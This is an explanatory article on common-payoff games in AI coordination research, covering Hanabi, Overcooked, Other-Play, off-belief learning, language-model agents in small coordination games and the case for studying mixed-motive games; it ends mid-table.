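# What common-payoff games show, and do not show, about coordination between humans and AI

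## What a common-payoff game is and how partners with one goal can still fail

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff for every outcome. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are more or less playing one. They succeed or fail together, depending on whether the sofa reaches the bottom intact, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Bad luck aside, they can fail only if they coordinate badly or lack the skill to move a sofa. Artificial intelligence researchers use such games to study whether a program can work with a person it has never met. Most of this work uses the card game Hanabi or a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked.

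### Three classes of game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players may be people or programs. Payoffs are numbers, and each player wants its own to be as large as possible. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions based on what a player has observed. If there is nothing to observe, a policy is just a single action or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. A set of policies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, tests for an equilibrium by holding every policy fixed except one player's, looking for a better policy for that player, and repeating the check for each of the others.

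Games differ most in how the players' payoffs relate to one another. In a common-payoff game the two numbers in every cell of the payoff table are equal (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, so every cell adds up to zero. The usual small example is matching pennies, in which the row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ:

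| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the best known:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1. In other mixed-motive games, the players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it.

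Many AI papers call common-payoff games "cooperative" or "fully cooperative". *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) avoids those terms because cooperative game theory is a different subject. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses a broader category, "pure common interest", for games in which any gain to one player goes with a gain to the others. Business partners who split every profit ninety to ten have a pure common interest in this sense, but they do not have a common payoff because they receive different amounts.

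### The matching game

Partners can fail even in the game shown in the first table above. The table could describe two drivers meeting on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass each other, and otherwise they collide. Keeping left and keeping right are both possible conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it is useful only if the partner follows it too.

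Suppose two developers, working separately, each build a program to play this game. Nothing in the payoffs favours either side, so each program settles on left or right by chance. The four possible pairings are equally likely. Two match and pay 1, and two clash and pay 0, so the average payoff is 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in robots that must swerve to avoid one another. Robots that learned in separate training runs which way to swerve crash half the time when paired. No training run failed and, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, "No agent is at fault". Neither developer could have found the problem by testing, because each program scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself.

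Players acting one at a time often can't recognise a bad arrangement and leave it. Against a partner who picks at random, left and right both give an expected payoff of 0.5, so two players who both choose by coin toss are also in equilibrium, with half the available payoff.

The best joint policy in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by deviating, the shared payoff would rise and the policy would not have been the best. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this point to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work. But an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy. Suppose both players earn 100 by choosing B together and nothing by choosing A together, and lose 10 if they split. A pair that has settled on A will stay there, even though their interests never conflict, because if either player switches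 alone, both lose 10. Garrido-Merchán proves the point with a game of this structure, and the gap between the poor equilibrium and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

### Many steps and hidden information

Most joint work takes more than one move, and the partners rarely see the same things. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, which the players may not fully see. Each player receives a private observation and chooses an action based on its own observations and actions so far. The players' combined actions, called the joint action, and the current state determine the probability of each possible next state. They also produce a single reward that every player receives.

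In symbols, a Dec-POMDP for *n* players consists of:

- a set of states S, with a distribution over starting states;
- for each player *i*, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ when the players take joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s;
- an observation rule Z(o | s′, a), the probability that the players then receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
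- one reward function R(s, a), shared by all;
- a number of steps H, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Player *i*'s policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action given hᵢ, the history of that player's own observations and actions. If each player has a separate Rᵢ instead of sharing a single R, the same structure can describe a zero-sum or mixed-motive game.

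A one-step example from Garrido-Merchán shows the effect of private observations. Someone is trapped behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Two rescuers must each pick a door without consulting each other, using only a private signal that is accurate 80 per cent of the time. The team scores 10 if both pick the correct door and −10 if both pick the wrong one, and it incurs a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could average 6. With a splitting penalty of 2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, for an average of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so the rescuers do best to ignore them, even though they are just as accurate as before, and always enter the same door together, for an average of 0.

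Coordination gets harder as the number of steps grows. A lone decision-maker can condense everything it has seen into a belief about the state of the world, but a player with a partner must also predict the partner's next action, which depends on a history the player never saw.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Write J(π₁, π₂) for the return of a pair of policies, the total discounted reward they earn on average:

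J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. The self-play score of a training run is J(π₁, π₂) where both policies come from that run. Cross-play tests together agents from separate runs. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score averages over who sits in which seat:

J_XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) + J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ) ]

In the matching game, every competent run has a self-play score of 1, but the average cross-play score across many runs is 0.5. Researchers call it inter-seed cross-play when the runs use the same method and differ only in their random seed. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. If agents trained by the same method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with anyone else, but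 agents that can may still fail with a person.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a partner never met before, without joint training or prior agreement. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this into a problem about learning methods. Several developers may agree on one learning algorithm, call it L. Each then runs it alone, and the resulting agents meet for the first time at the test. The task is to choose the L that maximises

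E[ J_XP(A, B) ], with A and B drawn from independent runs of L.

Their example is a matching game with ten levers. If every lever pays 1 for a match, strangers can only guess, and they average 0.1. If one lever's payoff is lowered to 0.9, self-play still settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so policies from separate runs match one time in nine and average about 0.11. Two players who each consider what a stranger would choose will pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. They earn about eight times as much with a policy that self-play would reject as second-best.

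People often coordinate without talking by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. To decide where to meet a friend lost in New York, for example, they draw on what they know about the city. Hu and colleagues deliberately remove this help by assuming that developers share no labels for actions or states, so only the structure of the game can single an option out. Treutlein and colleagues later proved that the best algorithm under this restriction still needs a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement the problem was meant to exclude. They suggest letting developers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

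In either version, the test partner is another agent built to work with strangers. A human partner may not fit that description, so a good zero-shot score is at most indirect evidence of how well an agent would work with people.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed Hanabi as a test for AI. Two to five players hold four or five cards each, and they hold them facing outwards, so that each player sees every hand except their own. The 50-card deck has five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of the following:

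- gives a hint, by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, at the cost of one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack.

The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the third life goes, or one round after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it has lost all three lives. (Much of the older research counts the cards played before the last life was lost, which makes scores hard to compare across papers.)

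Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs by both colour and rank. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. Someone who learns that a single card is red may conclude that it is safe to play, because nobody would otherwise have used a token on it. Programs trained together develop their own codes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, which works well provided the partner knows the convention.

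Carroll and colleagues also built the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup delivered gives both players 20 points, no matter who did the work, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever it is facing. A standard trial lasts 400 steps.

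The original study used five kitchens. *Cramped Room* is so tight that the cooks collide. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job, and in *Coordination Ring*, the two must circulate without blocking each other. *Forced Coordination* separates them so that neither can make a soup alone. In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but this is not obvious. Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks see everything, so they may never need to communicate, as Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2*. A cook can still misjudge what the other is about to do.

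### Points and what players value

In both games, "common payoff" describes the scoring rule. In game theory textbooks, a payoff is a numerical record of a player's existing preferences. An experimenter instead writes down a score and hopes that the players will adopt it as their goal. A program trained only on the score can be expected to pursue it, more or less, but people bring their own ideas of what the game is for.

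Hanabi players, for instance, may care about the average score or about perfect games, and a player who does better on one measure can do worse on the other. Bard and colleagues compared hand-written programs for the two-player game. SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and reached the perfect score of 25 in 29.6 per cent of its games. FireFlower averaged only 22.56 but was perfect in 52.6 per cent; its creator had aimed at winning outright rather than at a high average. FireFlower is the weaker player by the official score, but anyone who regards 24 as a loss would prefer it as a partner. Some people do seem to see the game this way, since Bard and colleagues noticed informally that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

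*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with both tomatoes and onions. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, although onion soup would earn more. The AI partner, trained with a varied pool of simulated cooks who all pursued points, ignores this preference and drops onions into the tomato soup, which makes it worthless. The two cooks share every point gained or lost, but their interests overlap only in part when judged by what the person wanted to cook. Assistance games model this difficulty by having the AI start without knowing what the person wants.

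## The case for studying coordination where payoffs are shared

People bring their own aims even to Hanabi and Overcooked, and research that treats the score as everyone's goal leaves those aims out. Its defenders think the simplification is worthwhile. Partners who have never met can fail to coordinate, a problem that did not arise for chess and poker programs, and this failure is easiest to study when neither partner has a reason to want it.

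### Why training that suffices for chess can fail a team

Programs that trained against copies or past versions of themselves have beaten expert human players at go, Dota and StarCraft. They played no humans during training, and Carroll and colleagues asked why the change of opponent did them no harm. Their answer is that the games were competitive. They illustrate it with a pair of small games whose payoffs fit in one table. The AI moves left or right, the human replies, and the number is what the AI receives:

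| | Human replies left | Human replies right |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves left | 1 | 8 |
| AI moves right | 3 | 7 |

First suppose the game is zero-sum, so the human wants the AI's payoff to be small. A competent human replies left to either move, which gives the AI 1 if it moves left and 3 if it moves right. The AI therefore moves right and expects 3. If the human blunders and replies right, the AI gets 7, so it does better than expected even though it was wrong about the human.

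Now suppose both players receive the number in the table. The AI expects the human to pick the better reply, worth 8 after a left move and 7 after a right move, so it moves left. If the human blunders by replying left, both get 1, the worst result in the table. A right move would have given them 7 if the human replied well and at least 3 if not, which makes it the better choice with anyone who blunders more than a third of the time. An AI can't learn how often a particular partner blunders by practising with a copy of itself that never does.

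Bard and colleagues explain the difference in terms of equilibria. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable: a player loses nothing by following one while the opponent follows another. Any equilibrium policy therefore has a guaranteed minimum payoff against every possible opponent, so finding one through self-play is enough. The matching game offers no such guarantee, since "keep left" and "keep right" each belong to a perfect equilibrium but cause a collision when combined. Hanabi also has bad equilibria. If players neither use hints to convey information nor interpret them that way, no player gains by being the first to try, and a learning program can get stuck there.

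There was some contrary evidence from Dota and a capture-the-flag video game, where AI programs trained in much the same way had already done well in teams with humans. Carroll and colleagues reply that the programs' individual skill may explain those results. A very good player can succeed with a partner it doesn't understand, at least in a game that rewards fast and accurate play. They therefore wanted a game in which coordination was hard.

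### Holding motives equal

When two players do badly in a mixed-motive game, an observer often can't tell whether they misunderstood each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who ignores the other's signal may have missed it, or may be pretending to have missed it. A common payoff removes the second explanation, because nobody gains by pretending. It also removes disputes over which equilibrium to choose, which Treutlein and colleagues describe as an additional difficulty in other games, although the players still have to choose one.

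When players have the same motives, a poor score can still come from bad luck, lack of skill or a failure to coordinate. Luck averages out over enough games, but ruling out lack of skill takes a control. Carroll and colleagues built one in simulation. They paired agents trained by self-play with a human proxy, a program that imitates recorded human play, and the pairs scored far lower than the agents did with copies of themselves. Some of that drop was inevitable because the proxy was a weaker player. So they trained another agent directly with the same proxy, as a "gold standard" for how well anyone could do with such a partner. This agent and the proxy scored lower than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, but much higher than those agents did with the proxy. The proxy was equally weak in both pairings, so its weakness can't explain why the self-play agents did worse with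 it. This control is much harder to arrange with a live person, which weakens the argument that shared payoffs isolate coordination when the person may simply be bad at the game.

Even a clean result shows only that coordination failed, not why. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the cause is hard to find in games as complex as Hanabi. They wrote nine much smaller common-payoff games for agents built on large language models, each meant to isolate a single difficulty, such as breaking a tie in a narrow tunnel. Two of the best-studied models still had high failure rates in seven of the nine. But Hayler and colleagues concede that their central example cannot distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no shared convention exists. They regard success in such games as necessary but not sufficient for real-world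 coordination.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also argues that machine learning research has neglected games in which players share some interests. Dafoe, Hughes and their co-authors used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort research papers by type of game, then counted how often other papers cited each type. Machine learning and reinforcement learning papers gave around 10 to 15 per cent of their multi-agent citations to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. Yet purely conflicting interests are rare among possible games. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

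The keyword method is rough, as the paper admits, and a count of possible games is weak evidence of how often people face each one. The count also supports studying mixed-motive games at least as much as common-payoff ones. By 2020 the field was turning to Hanabi and Overcooked. Dafoe and his co-authors welcomed this but also wanted work on mixed-motive games, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when motives are mixed. They treat pure common interest as the simplest setting in which communication is still hard. Even two people who want the same thing, know much the same about the world and can send each other unlimited data need enough common ground to understand each other's messages.

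### Hanabi as a research proposal

Bard and colleagues chose Hanabi because they wanted programs to acquire theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what others do by reasoning about their beliefs and intentions. For example, a driver who sees cars stopped ahead at a crossing can infer that the other drivers have seen a pedestrian, even if she can't see one herself.

Many earlier experiments on communication gave agents a free channel for arbitrary signals. Hanabi has no such channel, so players have to convey extra information through ordinary moves, which everyone sees. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners do this in their first game, giving partial hints about playable cards and trusting those they receive.

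Experienced players go further. In a move they call the finesse, Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. The white stack needs a 2, so Carol will probably take her card for the white 2 and play it. It is actually the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see her card and foresees the mistake. Alice could foresee it too, so the only sensible explanation for her hint is that Bob holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that she expects him to play it at once. He plays it, Carol's red 2 then fits, and the team has played two cards using one token. Bob can work this out without any prior agreement, as long as he trusts that Alice had a reason for her hint.

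The proposal contains two challenges. In the self-play challenge, a learning program controls every seat and tries to find the best policy for the whole team, either within 100 million turns of practice or with no limit. In the ad hoc challenge, an agent joins teammates it has never met. It watches them play ten games together, then replaces one of them for a single game, and its memory is wiped before the next trial. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 such trials for each team. Watching the ten games makes this challenge easier than zero-shot coordination.

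In the first tests, programs that scored over 20 points with copies of themselves often scored close to zero with one another, which shows how incompatible their conventions were. None of the programs could use the ten sample games, so the tests don't show whether a program could learn a stranger's conventions by watching.

### The lever game and Other-Play

A natural response to incompatible conventions is to train agents that don't rely on them. The lever game, with its nine equal levers and an odd one that pays 0.9, shows what such an agent would have to do. Suppose each player pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, since the players share no names for them. The expected score is

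0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)² / 9

If both players toss a coin to decide between the odd lever and a random pick from the other nine, they average about 0.25, more than twice what they get by always picking at random from the nine. The odd lever is the better bet even if the partner probably won't pull it, as long as the chance that they will exceeds about 11 per cent.

Self-play misses this solution because two copies that train together do, in effect, share names. They can settle on the fourth lever, say, and earn 1 every time. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to take this advantage away. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards exactly as they were. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Moving the odd lever is not, because its payoff would move with it.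 Write Φ for the set of symmetries and φ(π) for the policy π after relabelling by φ. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of the pair. Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

If both players always pull the fourth lever, relabelling makes the second player equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the objective is 1/9. If both pull the odd lever, relabelling changes nothing and the objective is 0.9. A learning program that maximises the objective therefore learns to pull the odd lever in every training run.

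The method requires only a small change to ordinary training. At the start of each practice game, each agent receives its own randomly relabelled version of the world. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours. If one agent uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see that hint as blue in one game and green in the next, so the agents never learn the code.

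Other-Play must be given the game's symmetries in advance, and it depends on a partner that reasons in a similar way. Paired with an ordinary self-play agent in the lever game, it would score nothing, because that agent never pulls the odd lever. Hu and colleagues prove that no learning rule does better than Other-Play when the partner also uses it, but Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof assumes only one best policy exists.

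Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random and average 0 in that round. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan averages 0.5 over the whole game. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. Training with Other-Play produces each plan about equally often, so the gain disappears on average across many separately trained agents.

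Some arbitrary conventions also survive because they break no symmetry. Hu and colleagues found one Hanabi agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot disrupt this convention, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour is named.

### Off-belief learning

The fifth-card code fails with strangers because the receiver must know why the sender acted. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) address this dependence in *Off-Belief Learning* by distinguishing grounded information, such as the colour a hint names, from what a player infers from the partner's habits, such as that the card is safe to play.

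In off-belief learning, an agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if a fixed reference policy π₀ had done it. It then chooses its own action on the assumption that everyone will play well from now on, according to the new policy π₁ that it is learning. The value of an action *a*, given the history *h* that a player has seen, is

Q(a | h) = E[ R(s, a) + V(next situation) ]

The average is over the states *s* that would be likely if π₀ had produced the history, and V is the expected future reward when all players follow π₁. The policy π₀ usually picks actions at random. A random player's hints reveal only the colour or rank they name, so an agent that reads hints as if they came from a random player uses only grounded information.

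Their example is a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob for free with a light bulb, end the game for a shared reward of 1, or pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too. Bob can then guess, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and take 0.5. What Alice should do depends on what she believes about Bob:

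| Alice's move | Bob knows her light code | Bob reads nothing into the light | Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | about −4.8 |

The first column shows the result of self-play. Each pair invents a code and earns 10, but half the separately trained pairs use the opposite code, and players with opposite codes lose 10 when matched. The second column shows off-belief learning. Bob reasons that a random Alice would have been as likely to switch on the light for either pet, so guessing earns 0 on average and he takes 0.5 instead. Alice expects this, so she removes the barrier for a reliable 5. The third column shows an older idea, the cognitive hierarchy, in which a first-level player chooses the best response to a random partner. That Alice ends the game, because showing the pet to someone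 who guesses at random would waste 5 points. Off-belief learning avoids her mistake because each player assumes that past moves were random but that future moves will be competent.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to a single π₁, provided that agents choose with a little randomness so that exact ties don't allow more than one result. The result is unique because beliefs about the past no longer depend on the policy the agents are learning. This fixes the best action at the last step, which fixes the best action at the step before, and so on back to the start. Two developers who agree on π₀ should thus arrive at compatible agents without exchanging them. In Hanabi, the grounded policy averaged almost 21 points, which suggests that conventions account for only the last few points.

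The procedure can also be repeated with π₁ as the new reference policy. A second-level agent assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible and informative. If the partner passed over a move that looked useful, the agent infers that the partner knew a reason not to make it. This brings conventions back, but each one builds on the level below, so separately trained agents should develop the same ones.

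Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries, but it does require the players to take turns. In the matching game from the first table of the previous section, both players move at once and there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first player's move from the second, who then assumes that the first player chose according to π₀. This gives a unique answer, but the answer may depend on who goes first, so the developers need to agree on the order as well.

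### What players lose without shared names

Ruling out shared names also rules out focal points, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. If one of the nine equal levers were painted red, two people would probably both pull it and earn 1. Other-Play would treat the paint as an arbitrary label and earn 0.9. An agent meant to work with people seems to lose a good deal by ignoring what they would notice first.

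The defence is that a label which seems obvious to one player may be arbitrary to another. Hayler and colleagues offer the best evidence for this, because language models read a game's description in words and can draw on any association those words carry. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither light code was inherently better, then concluded that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2 wrote that the opposite code was the natural one. Several models used alphabetical order, which puts the cat before the dog in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German.

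The models did worse when they were told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75 per cent of cases without this information, but in only about 5 per cent with it. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

Shared meanings did help in some games. In one variant of a small card game, agents had to map the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2, and either mapping paid equally well. Models that wrote their policies as computer code matched A with 1 almost every time and earned nearly the full score. A method that ignores names would have taken a safe but smaller reward. In the original version of the game, the reverse mapping pays more, and the models' tendency to follow alphabetical order lowered their scores. The same problem arose in a lever game where one lever paid slightly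 more, 1.01, and a big red arrow marked another. Either rule would have worked if everyone had used it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably took the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, and other models switched between the two.

Newer models have overtaken most of those in the study, but greater ability did not reliably improve results. Qwen3-14B found the safe solution to the cat-and-dog game, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among later models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

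Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short text that independent developers could all add to their agents' instructions. It tells an agent to avoid any signal that it could swap for a different, equally good one. With this text, the models consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game, and GPT-5.2's failure rate fell in five of the nine games. But in games that give partners time to establish a convention as they play, agents with the text kept taking the safe option instead. Hayler and colleagues accept this drawback because an agent that coordinates too little gets a modest score, while one that relies on an imaginary convention may get a disastrous one. That seems right for the payoffs in their games, but it would be less convincing where the safe option is worth almost nothing.

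In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) try to give agents something to coordinate on during the game. In their simplest test, two agents must pick the same card out of five, after seven rounds in which they can point at cards. Each agent sees the colours and positions in a different order. Other-Play stops the agents from always picking green, but gives them no reason to pick any other card. Benintendi and colleagues therefore show each agent which part of the scene its partner's network was attending to a moment earlier, and train it to attend to the objects the partner will look at next. Separately trained agents coordinated better with this addition than with Other-Play alone in the card game, a foraging game and one Overcooked kitchen. The method requires the partner to reveal its attention in a form the agent can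 read. Eye movements might serve for a human, but the experiments used only artificial agents.

All these methods also assume that both players know exactly which game they are in, and know that the other knows it. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out that this is true of Hanabi and Overcooked but of very few other settings. Their example is a team of rescue robots from several manufacturers, sent into an earthquake zone with different sensors and models of the task. They propose training each agent on its own slightly wrong version of the game, with the possible errors known to all the agents. In the lever game, if one agent's version has a wrong payoff, the two agents may disagree about which lever is the odd one out. They would then reason identically, but each would pull the lever that stood out in its own version, and they would earn nothing.

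## The case for studying partly conflicting interests first

Two players who disagree about which lever is the odd one out still want the same result, whereas players in a mixed-motive game may want different results. Some researchers think the field should concentrate on mixed-motive games. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area, gives three reasons in *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of its introductory course. First, most real interactions are mixed-motive, since members of a family, a sports team or a workplace have partly conflicting goals. Second, these interactions raise especially important and difficult problems. Third, companies already have commercial reasons to make AI agents perform well where everyone's goals are the same.

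The Cooperative AI Foundation based funding criteria on this view in *Research Grants 2025*. It told applicants that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, so reviewers were "significantly less likely" to rate work on fully cooperative settings highly for impact. It also said it would generally not consider projects on aligning one AI with one person, even though these technically involve two agents. The Foundation's grants up to then ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of nearly £150,000.

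We can infer little about how much harm mixed motives do from how common they are, since even colleagues who disagree over where to have lunch have mixed motives. The commercial argument matters to charitable funders, who have good reason to avoid work that companies would pay for anyway, but a researcher deciding which problem to solve first may not care who pays. The case therefore depends mostly on the third claim, that conflicting interests create difficulties of their own. For this the course refers its students to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and others, which treats conflict and miscoordination as separate kinds of failure. Conflict requires some difference in what the agents want, but miscoordination can happen without one, as in the matching game.

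The Cooperative AI Foundation expects AI agents to become less accommodating, because there is money to be made from agents that bargain well and resist exploitation. This is its answer to the objection that developers could simply build friendly, altruistic agents. It accepts that current language models are mostly accommodating and that nothing forces AI agents to be as selfish as the players in game theory textbooks.

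### Three games and four ideas of fairness

The best worked example of a difficulty peculiar to mixed motives comes from Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. It uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In this version the payoffs are lopsided:

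| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, and both are better for everyone than going alone. The trouble is in deciding which one counts as cooperating. A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes by combining the players' payoffs, and two simple ones are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller of them. Here is how they rank the outcomes of this game and of two familiar ones, with the numbers that Stastny and colleagues use:

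| Game | Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Both choose A | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | Both choose B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | They differ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −2 | −1 |
| | One defects | 0, −3 | −3 | −3 |
| | Both defect | −2, −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| | Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
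| | They differ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In pure coordination, both rules rank the two matching outcomes joint first. The players still need a convention to choose between them, but neither cares which outcome it selects. In the prisoner's dilemma, both rules rank mutual cooperation first. Two developers with different ideas of fairness would therefore aim for the same outcome, and would still have to stop the agents from defecting. In Bach or Stravinsky, ranking by the sum puts Bach first, while ranking by the smaller payoff puts Stravinsky first.

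Two other well-known rules favour neither. Suppose the players use a coin or some other random device that they can both see, and write *p* for the probability that it sends them to Bach. The first player then expects 2 + 2*p* and the second expects 2 − *p*. The Nash welfare function multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which is nothing here. The product

(2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*)

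is largest at *p* = ½, where the players average 3 and 1.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the best payoff they could hope for. The best payoffs are 4 and 2, so it also recommends a fair coin, which gives each player three quarters of their best. The four rules thus give three different answers.

Each of these rules has a justification beyond self-interest. The Nash rule gives the same answer if one player's payoffs are measured on a different scale, or if an option that nobody would have chosen is removed. Kalai-Smorodinsky lacks the second property but guarantees that nobody loses when there is more to share. Maximising the smaller payoff also guarantees this, but its answer depends on the scale. No rule has all the properties that people might reasonably want, and Stastny and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on which rule people prefer as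 inconclusive.

Conflicting interests don't always produce this kind of dispute. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider a symmetric version in which one concert pays 3 and 2 and the other pays 2 and 3. Under any impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player gets which payoff, the players toss a fair coin to choose between them. Impartiality also settles some lopsided games. If the two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule selects the second equilibrium, although the second player would do better there. In other lopsided games, each side can defend its favourite outcome on principle. Stastny and colleagues call this situation normative disagreement.

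### Why an easygoing partner does badly

Someone who will adopt any convention is an ideal partner in a common-payoff game. Stastny and colleagues examine how such a partner fares in other games by letting two agents talk before they play. Each agent announces which options it will accept. If the lists overlap, the agents pick an option at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each plays its own default.

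In pure coordination, being flexible can help an agent and never hurts it. An agent that announces "A or B" earns 1 whatever its partner announces, while an agent that accepts only A earns 0 if its partner's list and default are both B.

For Bach or Stravinsky, the agents announce welfare functions. One favours the larger total, which leads to Bach, and the other penalises inequality, which leads to Stravinsky. By default, each player follows the rule that suits it better. The average payoffs are:

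| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts total only | Player 2 accepts equality only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Equality only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
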